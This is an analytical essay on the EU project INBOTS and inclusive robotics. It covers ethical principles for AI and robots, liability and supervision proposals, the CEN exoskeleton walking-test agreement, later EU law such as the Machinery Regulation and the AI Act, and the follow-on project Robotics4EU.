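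For each goal, he gave examples of how AI, robots or other digital technology might help, and an ethical principle to guide their use. For poverty, he described software that uses daytime and nighttime satellite images to estimate how wealth is distributed in five African countries, with a reported reliability of 81%. Farm robots that sow and harvest could help reduce hunger, and drones could find poaching hotspots. For gender equality, he cited a study in which Amnesty International and the company Element AI used machine learning to measure abuse of women on Twitter. They classed 7.1% of the tweets sent to the 778 women in the study as problematic, or about 1.1 million in a year.

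Some of the principles give more guidance than others. Justice and equity govern access to water, so a water company may not serve only the rich. For climate action he offered only a "reflective equilibrium" between ethical demands, meaning that people should weigh them against one another until their judgements fit together. He chose the principles himself, which is in tension with the group's view that affected people should help to choose the values.

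He came closer to that view in the entry on inequality. He wrote that developers should come from every part of society, including minorities, vulnerable groups and as many women as men, and that auditors should have tools for finding bias in algorithms. He did not mention disabled people there. Hiring a more diverse staff is also a limited substitute for participation, because employees answer to the company.

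Films such as *Terminator*, and much of the press, present AI as a rival or a threat. Monasterio Astobiza's main argument in the article was that such stories create distrust, which may hold back a technology that could help with global problems. He compared the danger to the Salem witch trials of 1692, when a community acted on a false story with fatal results. He wanted all interested groups to help shape reliable, unsensational accounts.

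The comparison with Salem works only if the frightening story is false. His list of dystopian themes includes job losses from automation, autonomous weapons and computational propaganda, and governments had practical reasons to worry about all of these in 2021. He himself described how cities had used algorithms to predict antisocial behaviour, with crime statistics that directed police to poor neighbourhoods. The police recorded more offences there because they were watching more closely, and the new records then confirmed the prediction. That account is accurate and gives people a reason to distrust a technology, so people cannot judge whether a story is true by whether it slows the spread of AI.

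He conceded much of this. He accepted that someone may reasonably see an existential risk in general AI and also value useful applications of AI. He thought good intentions were not enough and that projects needed pilot tests to reveal harmful side effects. He also acknowledged that critics could see "AI for good" as *ethics washing*, in which a company talks about values to escape responsibility for its actions.

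His evidence is weaker than his concessions because he picked the examples subjectively, as he acknowledged, and many of them describe what AI could do rather than what it has done. The research institute DaSCI reviewed more than a thousand references for its own book on the subject, *Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías Digitales para los ODS* (2021). Monasterio Astobiza referred readers who wanted a more empirical approach to a 2020 study by Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues, who judged that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets under the goals and hinder 59. Giving an example of a benefit for each goal therefore leaves out the possible harms.

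At least one of his figures is misleading. He wrote that every training run of an AI model uses five times as much energy as an average car does in its lifetime. The paper he cited, by Emma Strubell and colleagues, gave a figure of that size for the emissions from an automated search through many possible model designs, and far lower figures for single training runs. The mistake exaggerates AI's environmental impact, so he was not simply collecting facts in AI's favour.

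Monasterio Astobiza described himself as optimistic about technology but rather pessimistic about the power structures that control it. This view fits the group's account of makers' values better than his argument about stories does. If the wrong people are choosing what goes into Carmen's robot, a more hopeful story about robots won't change their choices, and her distrust may be one of the few reasons they have to listen to her.

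## What INBOTS proposed for standards and law, and what followed

INBOTS worked on both laws and safety standards, which are harder for a company to ignore than a customer's distrust. Lawyers in the consortium covered liability, tax and rights, while DIN and several engineering partners covered technical standards. Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz set out ways of supervising robots across Europe.

### Liability, tax and rights

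Grau Ruiz led the part of the project that produced the white paper on legal, ethical and socio-economic aspects. Its summary on CORDIS reads as a plan, with more questions than answers. The team expected liability and insurance to need different solutions for different uses of robots, which is sensible. When a factory arm injures a worker, there is already an insured employer and a safety inspectorate, but if Carmen trips over her monitoring robot, there may be only her daughter and a company in another country.

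On intellectual property, the team meant to study whether organisations could share robotic technology through licences, and the legal consequences when a robot helps to make an invention. On work, it planned to assess how people in different sectors saw the effect of robots on jobs. The tax lawyers would look at how new international rules for taxing the digital economy might apply to robots. INBOTS's *Tools For Inclusive Robotics* (2020) records that they continued this work at a workshop in Málaga in March 2020. *Interactive Robotics* also has a part on the economy, intellectual property and taxation. On company responsibility, the team planned to talk to specialists and review international standards for self-regulation.

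The section on human rights, which was closest to the philosophers' concerns, was meant to describe more exactly how robots affect people whose rights need stronger protection, such as minors, dependent people and older people. It was also meant to cover gender. The same summary included a plan to study the public's fears about robots and determine which of them "actually deserve policy attention". That leaves experts to judge which of the public's worries matter, which is hard to reconcile with the philosophers' view that the public should help to decide.

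A second white paper, on regulation and risk, was to propose guidelines for managing the risks of interactive robots. The consortium based it on talks with European and national policymakers and the robotics industry. The summary does not mention users in those talks. According to the final report on CORDIS, the team reviewed the rules on product safety certification and liability, studied the plans at the time to regulate AI, and made new contacts with the authorities. The report does not include the team's recommendations to them.

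Some of the project's lawyers already had access to the EU institutions. The publications on CORDIS include a 2018 study of liability rules for drones that Andrea Bertolini wrote for the European Parliament. Bertolini and Erica Palmerini were also among the many contributors to a 2019 study for the European Commission on the safety of advanced robots and autonomous vehicles. Legislators commission many such studies and ignore some of them, so these don't show that the lawyers influenced legislation.

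### Who answers for a robot

At the Pisa conference, Coeckelbergh said that machines cannot be responsible on any definition of the word, so one could argue that responsibility has to stay with humans. But he said it is hard to tell which humans, a difficulty philosophers call the *problem of many hands*. He added that many things are involved too, because a robot is rarely a single technology.

Suppose an exoskeleton lets a patient fall in a rehabilitation clinic. One company made the motors and another wrote the control software. A therapist entered the wrong weight for the patient, and the hospital had put off an update. Each contributed to the fall and can plausibly blame the others. Coeckelbergh saw this as a question of inclusion, because he thought robotics is inclusive only if somebody can be held responsible for its effects on everyone, including people whom a robot's decision leaves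 out, and if someone can explain the decision to them.

The European Parliament had considered a different answer. As de Pagter recounts, a resolution of February 2017 raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. In 2018, 156 experts signed an open letter against the idea, arguing that it overestimated the technology and was legally and ethically inappropriate. Electronic personhood would also have done little for the patient in the clinic, because a robot has no money unless a person or company provides some, and people would still have had to settle who pays.

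Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz compared robots to banks. Public authorities supervise and stress-test banks because a bank's collapse hurts people who had no part in its decisions. A society that comes to depend on robots may be vulnerable in the same way, so they wondered whether it should have similar supervision and set aside money for disasters. They were therefore not surprised that others had proposed a register of robots, with compulsory insurance for each robot and emergency funds. They did not endorse the scheme outright, but suggested that registration or supervision fees could pay for whatever system Europe chose.

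Insurance would help with the problem of many hands, because the injured patient could receive compensation while the hospital and the manufacturers argued about fault. But the payment would not settle who should have acted differently. Some harms are also hard to insure because they involve no accident, as when Carmen's neighbour stops visiting because of the robot.

For the supervision itself, they described two main models:

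- *A European agency.* A committee would take the decisions. National authorities would have votes on it, and the Commission would have a representative without a vote.
- *A network of national authorities.* The EU would coordinate them, and the Commission would alert them to cases. The lead could fall to the country where the company has its head office. Alternatively, the authorities could choose the one best placed to draft a decision and seek agreement, with a European committee to break any deadlock.

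They warned that under the head-office rule, companies might settle wherever standards were lowest. They also allowed for mixtures of the two models. They did not choose between them, because the choice depended on how far member states were willing to commit, and they wanted to avoid paying for duplicate offices in every country after the pandemic.

They insisted that supervision must ultimately be human. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't specify which human. A technician watching Carmen's robot from the company's office would satisfy it, and so would Carmen with an off switch. Ricardo Morte, one of the six philosophers, was more specific. In an article that Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz summarise, he argued that people must be able to audit and control AI systems, including by stopping them.

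In the two authors' view, the law at first reacts to harm, with rules on liability, insurance and data protection. They thought it should later reward conduct that benefits society or the environment, and leave some room for self-regulation. Such incentives could make an accessible robot cheaper to sell, but only if someone has first defined what counts as accessible, which is ordinarily done through standards.

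### The standards work

The white paper on standards contains two strategies, according to the final report on CORDIS. One is for *active exoskeletons* (those with motors or other powered parts) in manufacturing, and the other is for *teleoperated surgical robots*, which a surgeon controls from a console. DIN's task was to analyse existing standards for interactive robots and find the gaps. The team also kept a list of standards on the project's website and explained which kind of standards document suits which purpose. Both strategies deal with robots used by trained staff, although the philosophers were mostly concerned with care.

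The most tangible result is CWA 17664:2021, which CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published in April 2021. A CEN Workshop Agreement is a voluntary document on which interested parties agree quickly, and this one took less than nine months from first meeting to approval. CEN's *Lower-limb wearable devices* (2021) states that such an agreement is not an official standard. INBOTS and EUROBENCH, the walking-robot testing project at Pons's institute, funded the work.

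The agreement describes how to test people walking on uneven ground in a leg exoskeleton, an orthosis (a brace or similar support) or an artificial leg. The wearer crosses a walkway with handrails and a ramp at least three metres long, which testers can tilt by up to 15 degrees and fit with different surfaces. These are sloping boards that form a ridge, a trough or a series of ups and downs; steps 22 to 88 millimetres high; soft mats; and an irregular surface with no flat patch as big as a foot. Motion-capture equipment records measurements such as the time taken, walking speed, steps per minute and how long each foot stays on the ground.

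CEN says the test's results are comparable only for the same person, because users' conditions differ. It also says the test is unsuitable for comparing orthopaedic devices in daily life, where people get tired, lose concentration or do two things at once. The agreement also doesn't give the measurements any clinical meaning.

Eighteen organisations developed the text, including five INBOTS partners: CSIC, Tecnalia, IUVO, Össur and Otto Bock. None was an organisation of disabled people, and none of the six philosophers took part. Anyone could comment on the draft on CEN's website for two months, but that mainly helps people who already follow standards work. The agreement defines an orthosis as a device that compensates for an impairment, which is the language of the medical model. A walking test needs a definition of this kind, and reliable measurements of walking are useful. Still, the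 philosophers' principles could have suggested further tests, such as whether a wearer can put the device on alone or adjust it as her illness progresses.

Standards for exoskeletons have moved slowly since then. In July 2026 the German occupational safety commission KAN wrote in *Standardisation of exoskeletons* (2026) that the first standards in the area were still being developed. KAN was presumably referring to workplace safety, because ISO (2026) had published a test standard for leg-worn robots in May. The ISO method uses a mechanical dummy as the wearer, which avoids CEN's problem that no two users are alike but leaves the user out of the test.

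BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes another standard, the planned EN ISO 25563, on how organisations should introduce exoskeletons at work. The process begins with stating what help the user needs and continues through selection and design to assessment and use. INBOTS had therefore identified a gap when it chose exoskeletons in manufacturing, and part of it was still open five years later. There is no evidence that its strategy influenced either document.

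### EU law since the project ended

Apart from the rules on medical devices, two laws now matter most for interactive robots. The EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023, and it applies from 20 January 2027. According to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, manufacturers must assess a machine's risks over its whole life, taking into account how autonomous it is and how they intend its behaviour to evolve. The paper concludes that the regulation does not cover robots comprehensively, but accepts safety as a sensible place to start. Under the regulation, the maker of Carmen's robot must consider whether it could knock her over, which is a different kind of question from whether her daughter should control the camera.

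The second law is the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, two months before INBOTS ended, and the EU adopted in 2024. It sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. In the 2024 text, AI counts as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that needs outside assessment under certain EU laws, which then included those on machinery and medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks and make human oversight possible. A feeding robot without AI falls outside the Act.

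An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

Neither law gives the group what it wanted. Article 16 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with the accessibility requirements of two EU directives, one covering the websites and apps of public bodies and the other covering listed products and services such as computers, phones and ticket machines. Robots are not listed, so it is unclear how much this helps someone who needs a voice-controlled robot arm. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, which helps some people but falls far short of universal accessibility.

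On participation, the AI Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may include involving stakeholders in design. The Machinery Regulation does not require manufacturers to consult users. A company can therefore sell a robot in the EU without meeting the group's demand that disabled people have a say in every phase of introducing robots. That demand remains a moral claim, supported by the Disability Convention.

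The AI Act's governance resembles the mixed model that Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz had allowed for. National authorities enforce much of the Act, and a European board has one voting representative for each member state, while the Commission's AI Office attends without a vote. The resemblance is not a sign of their influence, because the Commission had already published its proposal when their article appeared, and their article refers to it. They took their models from older EU laws on data protection, credit rating agencies and consumer protection.

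### The planned association and Robotics4EU

The consortium wanted an organisation that would outlast the grant, and one of its white papers describes the "candidate INBOTS AISBL", an international non-profit association under Belgian law. A permanent body seemed to have some support, since about 79% of voters at one of the Bucharest workshops had favoured an observatory or forum to follow robot regulation. The final report on CORDIS mentions a network of experts and a foundation for future debates, but no new association, and there is no sign that anyone founded the AISBL.

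A separate EU project, Robotics4EU, took up similar questions in January 2021, while INBOTS was still running. It also set out to overcome what it called non-technological barriers to robots in farming, healthcare, inspection and manufacturing. It seems to have consulted more of the public than INBOTS did. The project's report on CORDIS describes a survey with 1,232 responses from 15 countries and a consultation of 742 citizens in November 2021. The citizens were generally positive about robots but worried most about military robots, healthcare robots and those with advanced AI. Eighty-five percent thought it important to consider citizens' views when developing and regulating robots.

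Robotics4EU's main product was the *Responsible Robotics Compass*, an online tool for developers. According to Robotics4EU's *Charting the Course*, the tool covers legal, data, socio-economic, environmental and "human experience" questions. A developer answers questions about a robot's risks and what the company has done about them, then receives a score and recommendations. Digital Health Uptake's *Responsible Robotics Compass (RoboCompass)* adds that the project chose the topics and scoring method after consulting the public, roboticists and policymakers. The project also held four workshops where developers and end users played a board game about responsible robotics.

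The Compass has a set of questions and a score, which the philosophers' four principles lacked. Its weakness is that developers assess their own robots. Robotics4EU wrote in its plans for the underlying model that the score should be a reward and that the procedure should limit negative effects on companies. This may persuade more companies to use the Compass, but a hospital is unlikely to learn from a score meant as a reward that a robot is bad. Consulting the general public also cannot replace the judgement of people who would depend on the robot to eat or get out of bed.

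Robotics4EU gave broader policy advice in its *Responsible Robotics Advocacy Report* (2024). It called for an EU expert group to make the rules on robots more coherent, testing methods that could inform future policy, and the involvement of citizens and other stakeholders throughout a robot's life cycle. It also recommended compulsory technology ethics courses for engineering students.

Much of this would have fit in an INBOTS white paper, but Robotics4EU's published accounts of its results don't mention INBOTS. The one modest connection is LNE, the French national testing laboratory, which helped write the CEN agreement and then developed Robotics4EU's assessment model, as CORDIS's *Robotics with and for Society* records. LNE was not an INBOTS partner, and its work on both does not show that ideas passed from one to the other. European robotics is a small field, and people who work on the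 same problem for the same funder often reach similar conclusions.

### How others received the work

No published reply to the commentary or criticism of it is known, but this is not evidence that other researchers agreed with it. Monasterio Astobiza and colleagues had little room in it for disputable arguments, and critics would need to find the group's longer papers. The clearest use of INBOTS's work comes from inside the project, where Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz draw repeatedly on its preliminary white papers of 2019.

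The phrase "inclusive robotics" has spread, though not necessarily from Spain. Oliver Bendel wrote an entry on it in March 2025 for the *Gabler Wirtschaftslexikon*, a German encyclopaedia of economics, and Robophilosophy's *About Inclusive Robotics* gives part of the text in English. Bendel defines it as robotics for people with disabilities or impairments, with the goal of enabling them to participate fully in social life. The Spanish philosophers would have welcomed that goal. But Bendel's definition also covers replacing or enhancing body parts, and it applies only to disabled people, whereas the philosophers started from the vulnerability that everyone shares.

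De Pagter's study traces the language of ethics from EU policy into research on human-robot interaction, so it is a good place to look for the group's influence. It cites Coeckelbergh and Fosch-Villaronga, who both took part in INBOTS events, but not the project or the six philosophers. This one omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that a specialist could survey the field in 2023 without needing the group's work.

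De Pagter also helps explain why ideas like theirs have trouble reaching engineers. EU policy on robots and AI has relied on general, top-down principles such as fairness and respect for autonomy, and it is unclear how to apply these in a laboratory. Critics in the study call such ethics toothless, or fear that handing the issues to ethicists removes them from public debate. De Pagter proposes doing more of the work "midstream", between the funding decision and the finished product, when researchers choose what to measure and which values to design for.

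INBOTS had such an opportunity, since its philosophers were writing about participation and dignity while its engineers were deciding what a European walking test should measure. In its final report on CORDIS, the consortium says the project achieved its objectives, and it did produce the papers, meetings and standards document it had promised. The consortium also lists hoped-for effects, such as lower barriers to the market and a "measurable evolution" in public understanding of robots, but gives no measurements.
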